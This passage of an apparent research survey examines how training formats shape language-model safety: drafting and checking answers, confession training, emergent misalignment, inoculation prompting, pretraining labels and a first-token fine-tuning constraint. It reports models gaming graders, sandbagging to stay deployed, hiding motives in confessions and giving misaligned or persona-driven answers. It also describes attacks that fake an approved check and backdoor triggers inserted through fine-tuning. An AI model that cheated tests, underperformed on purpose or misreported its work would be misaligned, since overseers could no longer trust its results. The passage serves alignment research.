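Because the loss includes the draft, the model learns to outline harmful answers, including answers to requests it would previously have refused. On one evaluator's scale from 0 (harmful) to 1 (safe), the fine-tuned model's drafts for plain harmful requests averaged 0.62, while its final replies averaged 0.98. A company that runs the model on its own servers can hide the drafts, but anyone who downloads the weights can read them.

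The check can also fail. Across four kinds of request, the model wrote a harmful draft and then labelled it safe 2.4% of the time, and 8.0% for one kind of attack. Attackers can also imitate the format. When the researchers added a fake check that had already approved the answer, average attack success rose from 3.7% to 7.4%.

Reinforcement learning nearly eliminated harmful drafts, raising the average draft score from 0.79 to above 0.99. For a harmful request, the reward was 0.45 for a safe draft, 0.45 for a safe reply and 0.1 for following the format. A response that ended in a refusal therefore earned 1 if its draft was safe and 0.55 if its draft was harmful.

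This solves the exposure problem but undermines the original reason for the draft. If the model no longer writes down what a harmful answer would contain, the check has little to find, and the model must have recognised the danger before it began the draft. That may explain why Qwen's refusal rate on harmless requests that resemble attacks rose from 0.8% before any training to 11.2%, although its over-refusal fell on the two other tests. Training with the same rewards but no draft could show whether the draft still contributes anything.

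Drafting and checking also take time. Qwen needed 77 seconds instead of 58 for a set of mathematics problems. Adding 1,000 ordinary examples without a check to the training data taught it to skip the check on such problems, which cut the time to 62 seconds with little loss of safety.

### Confessions after the answer

When a model writes a check before its final answer, it can use the check as it answers, so it can replace a harmful draft with a refusal. A report written after the answer can't change it. If the model has already explained how to track a daughter's phone, it can only admit this in the report. A developer could have software read the report before releasing the answer, but then the software, not the model, would be making the correction.

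In reinforcement learning, a report written after the answer has an advantage over a check made before it. A check affects the answer, so the answer's reward also trains the check. If cheating raises that reward, training also reinforces checks that approve of cheating. A report can't affect an answer that already exists, so the developer can reward the report for honesty alone.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way. The model answers first, then writes the report in response to a system message. The report must cover both explicit and implicit instructions. A separate reward model scores the report on whether it lists all the instructions, assesses the answer accurately and covers uncertainties.

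In one example, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef that described a new sport in sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to make the counts look right. In its confession, it marked the instruction to describe a new sport as fulfilled and the one about sentence length as failed.

#### Why the two rewards must stay separate

Barak and colleagues describe a programming task where an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. If success gets 1 point, the honest attempt averages 0.1 points and the trick 0.5, so the model learns to cheat. Suppose a false confession also fools its judge half the time, while an admission, which is easy to support with evidence, convinces the judge 90% of the time. Admitting the trick then averages 0.9 points and denying it 0.5, so the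 model learns to admit it.

If the model lost its reward for the answer when it admitted to cheating, it would learn to lie, because cheating and lying would earn 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 in total, while cheating and confessing would earn 0 + 0.9 = 0.9.

OpenAI applies the confession's reward only to the tokens of the confession. If that reward also applied to the answer, the model could learn to misbehave because misbehaviour is easy to report accurately. For example, after an honest attempt at a hard problem, the model may not know whether its program works, so its confession might receive only 0.7. If it cheated and admitted it, the confession might receive 0.9. Even with the rewards separated, training one output may affect the other indirectly because both come from the same weights.

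Keeping the rewards separate does not discourage the trick itself, which still receives a reward of 0.5 compared with 0.1. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it.

#### What the models confessed to

OpenAI tested the model in situations designed to make it scheme, hack its reward, break instructions or make up facts. On average, it misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of all cases. Because that total includes cases where the model behaved well, the share of misbehaviour it failed to confess is higher. That share would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of all cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

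Almost all the failures came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not detect its mistake. Deliberate cheating is easier to report because the model has evidence of what it did.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, its reports changed little. When it had misbehaved, it was more likely after training to list the misbehaviour as a failure and less likely to say it was unsure. Confessions improved in this way for most types of misbehaviour but got worse for sandbagging. In many of the sandbagging cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but left out the reason, which was that it had read it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. The motive is the most important part of a sandbagging confession, because wrong answers alone could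 be honest mistakes.

A model that moves from "unsure" to a clear admission may have become more honest or just more thorough. The tests gave the model reasons to misbehave in its answer but little reason to lie about it afterwards. A stronger test would apply confession training to a model that already lies in its reports and measure whether it stops lying.

OpenAI tested what happens when the judge is easy to fool. On tasks like the chef's letter, it used the same weak model to score both the answers and the confessions. As the model being trained learned to write false word counts, the judge missed more of its failures, but its confessions of these failures became more accurate, approaching 100%. The incentive argument predicts this, but OpenAI did not do a matching run without the confession reward. A model that has learned a trick may be able to describe it easily even without that reward.

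Confessions also worked when the model answered without a chain of thought, which could make them useful if written reasoning becomes less informative. They cannot yet replace the chain of thought, because on many tests of whether a monitor could detect the influence of a hint or a bias, the monitor did worse with the confession. Barak and colleagues note that the fixed format may also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about.

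None of these results shows that the report's special format is necessary. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before this training, and a user could ask the same questions in an ordinary follow-up message. Comparing the report with a follow-up message after identical training would show whether a separate place for honest reports adds anything beyond training the model to be honest everywhere.

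## How prompts and surface form decide where a trained behaviour appears

The formats described so far mostly concern the response, but the model learns each response in the context of its prompt. If the training prompts share a feature, such as a template or a fixed instruction, the model may later show the trained behaviour mainly when that feature is present.

### Emergent misalignment and prompts that resemble the training data

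Betley and others discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming tasks in which the assistant's code contained security flaws that nobody had asked for. The model then also misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming, for example by suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly. Betley and others noticed that the model misbehaved more when a question came in a coding context, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*.

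Dubiński and colleagues tested how far this dependence goes by asking eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, with and without a cue from the training data. One cue was a coding template, a system prompt that told the model to give its answer as a Python string. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Training | Cue added to the test prompt | Without the cue (%) | With the cue (%) |
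|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chats | Coding template | under 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | Coding template | under 0.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Coding template | under 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | Coding template | under 2.1 | 43.3 |
| GPT-4o, insecure code and then 10,000 helpful chats | Coding template | near 0 | 0.41 |
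| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | A note that the answer is for a class | near 0 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4o, recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | A fishing trip instead of a road trip (one question) | 0 | 8.7 |

GPT-4o without this fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers with the coding template, so the template alone does not cause them. Mixing helpful chats into the fine-tuning data removed the misbehaviour from ordinary conversation but not from responses to prompts that looked like code. A developer who tested only ordinary questions would have concluded that the model was safe. Training on helpful chats afterwards worked much better, but did not completely remove the effect.

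These percentages can be compared only within a study. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that measured rates of emergent misalignment depend on the questions, the judge model and the thresholds for counting an answer as misaligned. They also cite evidence that the response format strongly affects these rates.

The fish recipes show that a cue can be a topic as well as a format. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of topic and task (what the user wants the model to do) in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They built 12 sets of harmful training examples, one for each combination of three topics (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). When a model was trained on one set, misalignment spread easily to other topics but less easily to other tasks.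 For instance, a model trained on harmful tutoring in one topic was more misaligned when tutoring in other topics than a model trained on harmful critiques.

Askin and colleagues found the same pattern in a small model trained on artificial data, where they could set the similarity of topics and tasks exactly. But tasks differ in more than surface format. A request to summarise a passage leaves little room for a harmful answer that still makes sense, and they found that prompts with more room for such answers produced more of them.

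### The same content as advice and as code

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, changed the form of the training data while trying to keep its content. They rewrote two datasets that cause emergent misalignment (bad medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music) as programming tasks, and a third (insecure code) as conversations in which a user asks for advice. In one original example, a user asks what music the assistant likes, and it answers that it has a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos. In the code version, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favourite kind of music, and the function returns the same sentence.

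The rewriting reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. Li and colleagues attribute this to the test questions being ordinary conversation, which resembles advice more than code. That fits the two datasets they turned into code, but their account of the opposite conversion is inconsistent. In the introduction, they write that the same data causes more misalignment as advice than as code, so turning insecure code into advice should increase misalignment. In the results, they report that misalignment fell for all the datasets they tested. If turning code into advice also reduced misalignment, resemblance to the test questions can't be the whole explanation, and the rewriting itself may have weakened the data.

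The rewriting also changed some of the content. In the insecure code example, a filter that should accept only a company's own web addresses has an unescaped dot, which lets some other addresses through. The original response only contains this flaw, but in the advice version the assistant also tells the user that the dot is fine and doesn't need correcting. Turning medical advice into code removes the patient, so a worried blood donor's question becomes a task about data fields, such as whether someone takes supplements. A wrong rule in a function may look like a bug, while the same rule told to a patient looks like malice or carelessness. The music example comes closest to changing only the format.

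Li and colleagues also extracted a direction associated with misaligned answers from each trained model's internal state and compared these directions across models. A similarity of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. In Qwen2.5-32B, the directions learned from medical advice and from unpopular tastes had a similarity of 0.80. When the unpopular tastes were in code form, the similarity fell to −0.12. Converting that dataset to code seems to have left most of its content unchanged, so this is fairly good evidence that form affects what a model learns. However, the estimate of a model's direction is noisier when the model gives few misaligned answers.

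#### Predicting where misalignment appears

Li and colleagues could predict, before any harmful training, which prompts would later draw misaligned answers. They recorded each original model's internal state at the last token of each of 822 prompts from real users. They did the same for the training prompts, averaged those states, and measured how far each user prompt's state was from the average. After fine-tuning, a judge model scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 100 (evil).

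Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between a prompt's distance and how evil the answer scored was −0.73. A value of −1 would mean that a more distant prompt always drew a less evil answer, and 0 would mean no relationship. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07. When Li and colleagues instead told the original models to be evil, the scores had no consistent relationship with distance. They therefore reject the idea that emergent misalignment is simply a switch to an evil persona, because such a persona should appear everywhere.

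The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well distance from the training data predicts the answer to a single prompt, because Li and colleagues first averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best-performing layer of each network. With the medical, financial and sports data, the prompts nearest to the training data were also the most open-ended, so part of the correlation may arise because open-ended prompts leave more room for a harmful answer.

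Distance also did not predict the effect of tiny changes in form. When Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of a question, its average score varied by 52 to 74 points, depending on the model. A more detailed measure, which they fitted to the trained models' answers, predicted these changes in score moderately well.

### Inoculation prompting

If a feature of the training prompts can limit where a behaviour appears, a developer can add one on purpose. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Two groups introduced it independently in October 2025. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, illustrated it with a model that should learn to write in capitals but not in Spanish:

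1. They took school mathematics problems and rewrote the answers in Spanish and in capital letters, keeping them correct.
2. When they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on this data, it learned both habits and carried them over to unrelated conversations.
3. They then put the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, left the answers as they were, and fine-tuned a fresh copy.
4. They removed the system prompt and tested the model on unrelated conversations. It answered in English, often in capitals.

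When the system prompt asked for capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish with almost no capitals.

The instruction probably works by reducing the loss from the trait it names. Suppose a training answer starts with "PRIMERO", Spanish for "first". Without an instruction to answer in Spanish, the model might give Spanish a probability of 0.01, and capitals a probability of 0.01 given that the word is Spanish. Each choice then adds −log 0.01, or 4.6, to the loss. With the instruction, the probability of Spanish might be 0.95, which adds only 0.05, while the capitals still add 4.6. Nearly all the remaining loss comes from the capitals, so the model mostly learns to write in capitals.

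Deliberative alignment uses the same principle in reverse. The developer deletes the rules before training to make the text that depends on them surprising, while the method here keeps the instruction until training ends so that the unwanted text stays unsurprising.

#### What the instruction has to contain

Tan and colleagues applied the method to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced misalignment in all three. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data, such as writing insecure code, and showed it even without the instruction.

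The instruction's meaning mattered. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the assistant's code worked, but a placebo with nearly the same wording and no mention of errors did not. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a model to write in capitals when its system prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". The same prompts, which relied on these associations, worked as inoculations after this training but not before it, so their effect depended on what the model had learned to associate with the words.

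Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method in four other settings.

| Model | Wanted skill | Unwanted behaviour in the data | What the instruction says | Result without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B base | Writing Python functions | Code that passes only the test shown | Write code that works only on this test | With two of four instructions, more correct programs than before training |
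| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Rating restaurant reviews | Higher ratings for reviews that mention ambiance | Reviews that mention ambiance have higher ratings | The best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Gemma-2B-Instruct | Finding greatest common divisors | Telling users that they are right | Behave as if the user's solution is correct | Less agreement with wrong solutions for most instructions, usually with slightly lower accuracy |
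| Qwen2-7B base | Persuasive replies on Reddit | Harassment | Write a mean reply | Less harassment with four of five instructions than with a polite instruction added only at use |

In the first row, every training example was a cheat, such as a smallest-prime-divisor function that always returned 2. The model could still use these examples to learn Python syntax and how to follow a request. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to use C#, worked much worse.

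### Why asking for a behaviour can prevent it

Both groups propose that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) similarly proposes that in preference training, once the prompt makes a behaviour likely, the update no longer has to account for why the training signal favoured it.

Wichers and colleagues turn the idea into a simple formula. Let B₀ be how often the model shows the behaviour before training, and Bₛ how often it does so before training when the instruction asks for it. Let B* be the level that training teaches. After training with the instruction, the rate on ordinary prompts is

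B₀ + k × (B* − Bₛ)

where k is the share of the trained change that carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose every training example shows the behaviour (B* = 100%) and k is 0.8. If the instruction already produces the behaviour 90% of the time, training raises the ordinary rate by 8 percentage points. If the instruction produces it only 10% of the time, training raises it by 72 points.

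The formula implies that instructions work best when they reliably produce the unwanted behaviour before training. In four tests, Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how reliably an instruction did this and how well it worked. A developer can therefore compare candidate instructions without fine-tuning a model for each one. But a good candidate may be hard to find. In the experiments for *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), instructions to give harmful advice often failed to produce any, possibly because the model refused.

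None of the instructions in the first row of the table made the untrained Qwen model cheat, yet several prevented it from learning to. Wichers and colleagues suggest that this base model was bad at following instructions. In their formula, an instruction that changes nothing before training can help only if k is small, which would mean the model has tied the behaviour to the prompt.

The method can also be fragile. In the test with users' wrong solutions, the instruction was much less effective when it told the model to "respond" rather than "behave" as if the user was right. In some settings, the protection weakened as training went on. In a later test with more realistic reward hacks, simple instructions did little, while a long one based on the prompt that had generated the data worked. In such cases, developers would need to know in some detail what they want to prevent.

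#### Use at Anthropic

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in the reinforcement learning of its production models, according to Dubiński and colleagues, who cite a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and others. That paper found that the technique substantially reduced the emergent misalignment that comes from reward hacking. The instruction can be as mild as a statement that reward hacking is allowed on coding tasks. Hacking is then something the model was permitted to do, so learning it doesn't imply that the model is malicious.

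In reinforcement learning, unlike in the two October studies, the model learns from its own responses, usually with a chain of thought. Good results in one kind of training therefore do not guarantee good results in the other.

### Has the behaviour gone, or is it tied to the prompt?

The main objection to inoculation prompting is that the model may still have learned the unwanted behaviour, but tied it to the training prompt. Wanted behaviour could also become tied to the prompt, since every training example of it includes the instruction. In the formula, this is a small k for everything the model learns.

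If the objection is right, an irrelevant but constant training prompt should also suppress what the model learns, and varying the wording of an inoculation prompt should undo some of the suppression. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues tested both predictions in early 2026 in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, using seven setups based on the two October papers. They concluded that fixed training prompts make both wanted and unwanted traits depend on features of the prompt.

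In most setups, an irrelevant prompt, such as a made-up persona, weakened at least some of what the model learned. A fixed inoculation prompt usually suppressed the wanted trait along with the unwanted one. Replacing the fixed prompt with thousands of rewordings restored much of the wanted trait, but in most setups the unwanted trait returned too. When the model was supposed to learn French but not playfulness, French came back with only a little playfulness. On a set of reward hacking examples, the rewordings removed most of the protection.

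These experiments used small models and one training run per condition, and the results were mixed. With Spanish and capitals, irrelevant prompts made the traits generalise *better*. Rewording the prompt makes it a less reliable cue, but may also make it a weaker inoculation. The tests therefore show that part of the effect can come from tying behaviour to the prompt, but not how large that part is.

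The loss mask may matter too. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) reports that inoculation suppresses co-occurring traits more strongly when the loss covers the prompt as well as the response.

#### Harmless prompts that bring the behaviour back

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", then tested it for misalignment under other system prompts. Harmless prompts, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", brought back substantial misalignment. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

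Even a prompt that means the opposite of the inoculation prompt can trigger the trained behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset of 90 answers that match Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. After ordinary training, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same unusual answer format as the training data. They trained other copies with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of these copies called themselves Hitler 1% of the time or less, but with the inoculation prompt restored, they did so nearly 100% of the time. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also made them give the name in many responses, although the results varied widely between training runs. Copies trained with a differently worded inoculation prompt had far fewer unintended triggers.

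Training a model on its own responses can reduce the misalignment that prompts bring back. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under an instruction that asked for them. When the test prompt included that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own responses, and 21.6% of the time if it had trained on another model's. After it had trained on its own responses, harmless prompts and prompts with the opposite instruction had no effect. These results are encouraging for reinforcement learning, but Qwen3-32B did not benefit from training on its own responses. Adding a chain of thought to the training data reduced the misalignment that prompts could bring back but did not eliminate it.

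Using a made-up word does not avoid the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a model that learns a new token, which is then used to mark unsafe training examples. On one set of questions, the model's misalignment rate was 21% by default, 38% when the test prompt mentioned a sandbox, 43% when it mentioned a simulation, and 51% when it mentioned quarantine. Prompts that negated the training instruction often still brought out the behaviour.

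*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a way to anticipate such triggers. The prompts that brought a behaviour back most strongly were those that put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. Similarity of wording or meaning was a worse predictor. Li and colleagues' result about distance is similar, but both findings are correlations, and the hidden-state result covers only two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

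### Stratified inoculation prompting

Dymkiewicz and colleagues trace these failures to missing information in the training data. If every example has the same inoculation prompt, the data don't show that the wanted behaviour should continue without that prompt, or that the unwanted behaviour should stop under other prompts. Their method, stratified inoculation prompting, supplies this information by treating two groups of examples differently.

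Examples that may contain the unwanted behaviour keep the inoculation prompt. A small group of clean examples, which show only the wanted behaviour, gets a variety of other prompts. For a model that should learn French but not capitals, Dymkiewicz and colleagues used prompts of four kinds:

- a neutral instruction to be a supportive assistant;
- an unrelated fact, such as where snow leopards live;
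- a request for the opposite, here lowercase letters only;
- the inoculation prompt itself, with an order not to follow it.

Clean examples made up only 5% of the distinct data, so they were repeated until they filled 25% of the training set. In an early version with 5,000 training positions, 250 clean examples filled 1,250 positions, so each appeared about five times.

Tests of the method covered six pairs of wanted and unwanted behaviour, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In all six, the unwanted behaviour appeared less often than after ordinary inoculation, including under kinds of prompt absent from training. On average, the models also kept more of the wanted behaviour. In the three pairs that involved harmful advice, the method also reduced emergent misalignment more than ordinary inoculation did.

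Dymkiewicz and colleagues compared stratified inoculation with a version that used the same examples, repeated the same number of times, but put the inoculation prompt on all of them. This version improved on standard inoculation, but stratified inoculation was still better at both suppressing the unwanted behaviour and keeping the wanted one. The two versions differed only in their prompts, so the remaining gain came from pairing the same responses with different prompts.

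The clean group, meaning the examples trained without the inoculation prompt, has to be free of the unwanted behaviour. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues mixed responses with that behaviour into the group, it spread to ordinary prompts. Adding the inoculation prompt to clean responses did little harm, so a developer who is unsure whether an example is clean should add the prompt.

Such clean responses even help, because they weaken the inoculation prompt as a trigger. In tests, replacing up to half of the responses under that prompt with clean ones reduced the unwanted behaviour there roughly in proportion. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also tied the behaviour to a password, which a company could delete from users' messages before the model reads them.

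None of this removes the unwanted behaviour from the model, and some of that behaviour still appears under ordinary prompts. A model trained only on clean examples showed less of it on average across prompts. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also built their data so they knew which examples were clean, and they did not search systematically for prompts that would get around the method.

### Restoring a safety prompt after fine-tuning

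Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. To protect them, *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) recommends fine-tuning without a safety prompt, then adding one when people use the model, a method called "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing".

"Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning" proposes fine-tuning a model without a safety prompt, then adding one when the model is used. This significantly limited the rise in unsafe behaviour in tests on Llama 2-Chat, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, with training data that included mathematics problems and medical conversations. A plausible reason is that fine-tuning changes the model most for prompts like those in the new data. A prompt with safety instructions looks different, so the model would keep more of its original behaviour when it gets one. The two kinds of prompt must still be similar enough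 for the new skill to carry over.

Wichers and colleagues used this method as a baseline, and inoculation prompting generally did better. When a model had learned to agree with users' wrong solutions, even the best of seven warnings that the user might be wrong reduced the agreement only slightly. But their training data taught the unwanted behaviour directly, whereas Lyu and colleagues were trying to stop seemingly harmless data from weakening refusals the model had already learned. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which method better protects existing refusals.

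### When a difference in format becomes a condition

In all these experiments, the trained behaviour can come to depend on whatever distinguishes the training format from the test format. The distinguishing feature was a coding template in the insecure code experiments and a fixed instruction in inoculation prompting. In Lyu and colleagues' method, it was a safety prompt that was absent during training.

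Models do not always make a trained behaviour conditional on a difference in format. Irrelevant prompts did not suppress writing in Spanish or capitals, and GPT-4o, unlike GPT-4.1, hardly reacted to the educational cue (0.3% misaligned answers). A feature is probably more likely to become a condition if the training data also contains examples that lack it and show different behaviour. Mixing insecure code with helpful chats provides this contrast, as do the varied prompts in stratified inoculation.

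The rule applies to good behaviour as well. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests for secret tracking, and every example has the same system prompt and a one-sentence question. The refusals may then be weaker when a parent brings up their daughter's phone halfway through a long conversation, or when the model can install the app itself. Varying the training prompts should help. Anthropic's safety training improved when it added tool descriptions to the prompts, even though Claude never needed them. The developer also needs to test the model on prompts unlike the training data, to see whether the refusals carry over, and on prompts that resemble any harmful examples in that data, which can reveal behaviour that ordinary tests miss.

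## Changing the loss or the architecture instead

A developer who doesn't want a model to write insults can label the insults in its training data, delete them, or leave the data alone and change the loss so that the model imitates them less. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tried all three approaches on the same data, which makes its comparison unusually direct. Its models had only 124 million parameters and used the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 model, from 2019, so the scores are now of historical interest.

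### Five ways to learn from bad text

Korbak and colleagues pretrained models from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens, with three aims: avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal details such as email addresses, and writing Python code that follows the language's style guide. An automatic scorer gave each sentence or line of code a reward R, higher for text that better met the aim. In the table, s is one sentence or line, p(s) is its probability given the text before it, t is a threshold, and α and β are settings that the researchers chose.

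| Method | Loss | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | −log p(s) | Imitates everything |
| Control tokens | −log p(label, s) | Learns to write good text after a "good" label and bad text after a "bad" one |
| Filtering | −log p(s), only for documents whose average R is above t | Never sees the worst documents |
| Unlikelihood | −log p(s) if R is above t; otherwise −α × the sum of log(1 − p(token)) | Makes the tokens of bad passages less likely |
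| Reward weighting | −exp(R/β) × log p(s) | Imitates better passages more strongly |
| Advantage weighting | −α × exp((R − V)/β) × log p(token), plus (1 − α) × (V − R)² | As above, but relative to V, the reward that the model predicts through an added output |

Suppose a sentence ends in an insult to which the model gives a probability of 0.2. The ordinary loss for that word is −log 0.2, or 1.61, and training reduces it by making the insult more likely. The unlikelihood loss with α = 1 is −log 0.8, or 0.22, and training reduces it by making the insult less likely. Reward weighting with R = −1 and β = 1 multiplies the ordinary loss by 0.37, which gives 0.59. Training still reduces this smaller loss by making the insult more likely, so the model still learns to write it.

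The researchers started each text with the "good" label when using the model trained with control tokens. The model's average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. This score is a classifier's estimate of the probability that a text is toxic. They measured general ability by the KL divergence from GPT-3, a much larger model, and looked for methods that no other method beat on both measures. Only control tokens qualified for all three aims.

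Filtering came first or second in avoiding bad text, but it reduced general ability more than any other method for two of the three aims. The two weighted losses reduced bad text only slightly, which fits the example above, and also reduced general ability. Unlikelihood worked well for toxicity but did little for the other aims. The one clear weakness of control tokens was on a test of writing working code, where filtering did better.

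The researchers used the same scorers for training and testing, so the results measure how well the models learned the scorers' criteria, which may differ from what people object to. They also used another language model to search for prompts that would elicit bad text. The models trained with control tokens resisted these prompts much better than ordinary models did, but their scores were still getting worse after ten rounds.

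Labels probably do well because the model can still learn grammar and facts from a bad passage, while the label accounts for what is bad about it. Inoculation prompts rely on the same effect and have the same drawback. The model can still write bad text after a "bad" label, so the developer has to control who can supply one.

Korbak and colleagues got better results when they used labels from the start of training. The score for personal details, where lower is better, was 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 when they introduced labels only for the second half.

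### Labels in larger models

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a model with 1.7 billion parameters and about 600 billion tokens of data. They scattered a warning tag across 5% of token positions in unsafe passages and left safe passages unmarked. When the model writes, software keeps several candidate continuations, checks how likely the tag is to come next in each, and discards the half with the highest probabilities, so the model never has to write the tag.

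After harmless fine-tuning on mathematics, which tends to weaken refusals, attack success was about 8% for the model with tags in pretraining and about 30% for the model with tags only in the later instruction training. But the first model was also pretrained on unsafe web pages rewritten with context, refusals and moral lessons. Without any tags, these rewritten pages lowered attack success from 38.8% to 20.0%. The remaining fall, from 20.0% to about 8%, is a better estimate of what the tags and the special decoding contributed together.

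In the same experiments, pretraining on only the safest data *raised* attack success from 38.8% to 43.8%. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) suggests one reason why deletion can fail, using an artificial world of drugs and their effects. A model in this world is allowed to say that drug B leads to heart failure, since patients need to know about side effects, but it must not name a drug for someone who wants to cause heart failure. Filtering removed every sentence of the second kind, but the model could still work backwards from the first kind. It gave harmful answers to 30.6% of requests when the researchers supplied the start of the response, and to 43.2% after harmless fine-tuning.

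Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought both attack success rates close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. In their own method, the researchers kept the filtered data and added a short verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", after each stretch of text. This gave attack success rates of 7.6% and 2.2%, with 75.0% accuracy on legitimate questions. The verdicts continue in fine-tuning and in use, and the model learns to stop writing after "unsafe", so part of the gain may come from having a filter inside the response rather than from what the verdicts taught the model during pretraining. These figures are for a 135-million-parameter model, though the method also reduced attack success in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on real web text.

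Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, training models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. They replaced the label with a short first-person reflection on how the preceding text relates to a written constitution. The reflections appear in about 10% of documents, each introduced by a special token, and average 53 tokens. They added only 0.55% to the training data.

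One of their baselines changes the loss instead of the text, keeping the harmful documents in place but masking them. The models trained on reflections followed the constitution better and were harder to attack than this baseline. This comparison is the closest large-scale counterpart to the 2023 one, but it doesn't isolate format, because the reflections also add arguments about values that the masked documents lack.

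#### When to start

The same researchers also compared including reflections throughout pretraining with adding the same reflections only at the end, keeping the number of tokens in the loss equal. On moral dilemmas unlike the training data, models trained with reflections throughout made safer choices, and their advantage grew from about 4 percentage points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 19 points for the larger one. For resistance to disguised harmful requests, adding the reflections at the end was enough. The benefits shrank when the later chat training didn't match the character the reflections had established.

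In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when the tags, rewritten pages and refusals described above were introduced. Starting at the beginning usually gave the safest responses with the decoding method that uses the tags, but starting after 20% or 60% of pretraining was usually safer with ordinary decoding. A later start also means fewer safety examples, but safety didn't rise steadily with their number, so quantity alone can't explain the result.

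Filtering remains a better choice than labelling for removing knowledge, because a label is meant to let the model learn from the text it marks. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from pretraining data token by token, and the method became more effective as models grew. Their largest models needed about 7,000 times as much computation to reach a given level of medical ability as they would have without filtering.

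### Holding the first tokens in place

Pretraining labels are out of reach for a company that only lets customers fine-tune its finished model. It can, however, choose the loss used for their data. Qi and colleagues, who had found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response, designed a loss that protects those tokens:

L = −Σ (2/βₜ) × log σ(βₜ × log[p(yₜ) / p₀(yₜ)])

Here p(yₜ) is the probability that the model being trained gives to the target token at position t, p₀(yₜ) is the probability that the original safe model gives it, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At each position, the training signal equals the ordinary one multiplied by

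w = 2σ(βₜ × log[p₀(yₜ) / p(yₜ)])

At the start, the two models are identical, so w is 1 and training proceeds as usual. w falls as the target token becomes more likely than it was in the original model, and it falls faster when βₜ is larger. Qi and colleagues set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

Suppose a customer's harmful example has "Sure" as its second token, and training has raised that token's probability from 0.001 to 0.01. The multiplier is then about 0.02, so the example has almost no further effect on that token. If the probability of the token at position 50 also rises tenfold, its multiplier is 0.89, so the model keeps learning that token nearly as fast as before.

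The table gives attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which started at 0% to 1.7%, after fine-tuning with each loss.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary loss (%) | First-token constraint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 4.6 |
| Examples of an assistant that obeys every order | 79.5 | 8.1 |
| Harmful examples tied to a secret trigger, tested with the trigger | 90.9 | 10.9 |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4 | 3.2 |
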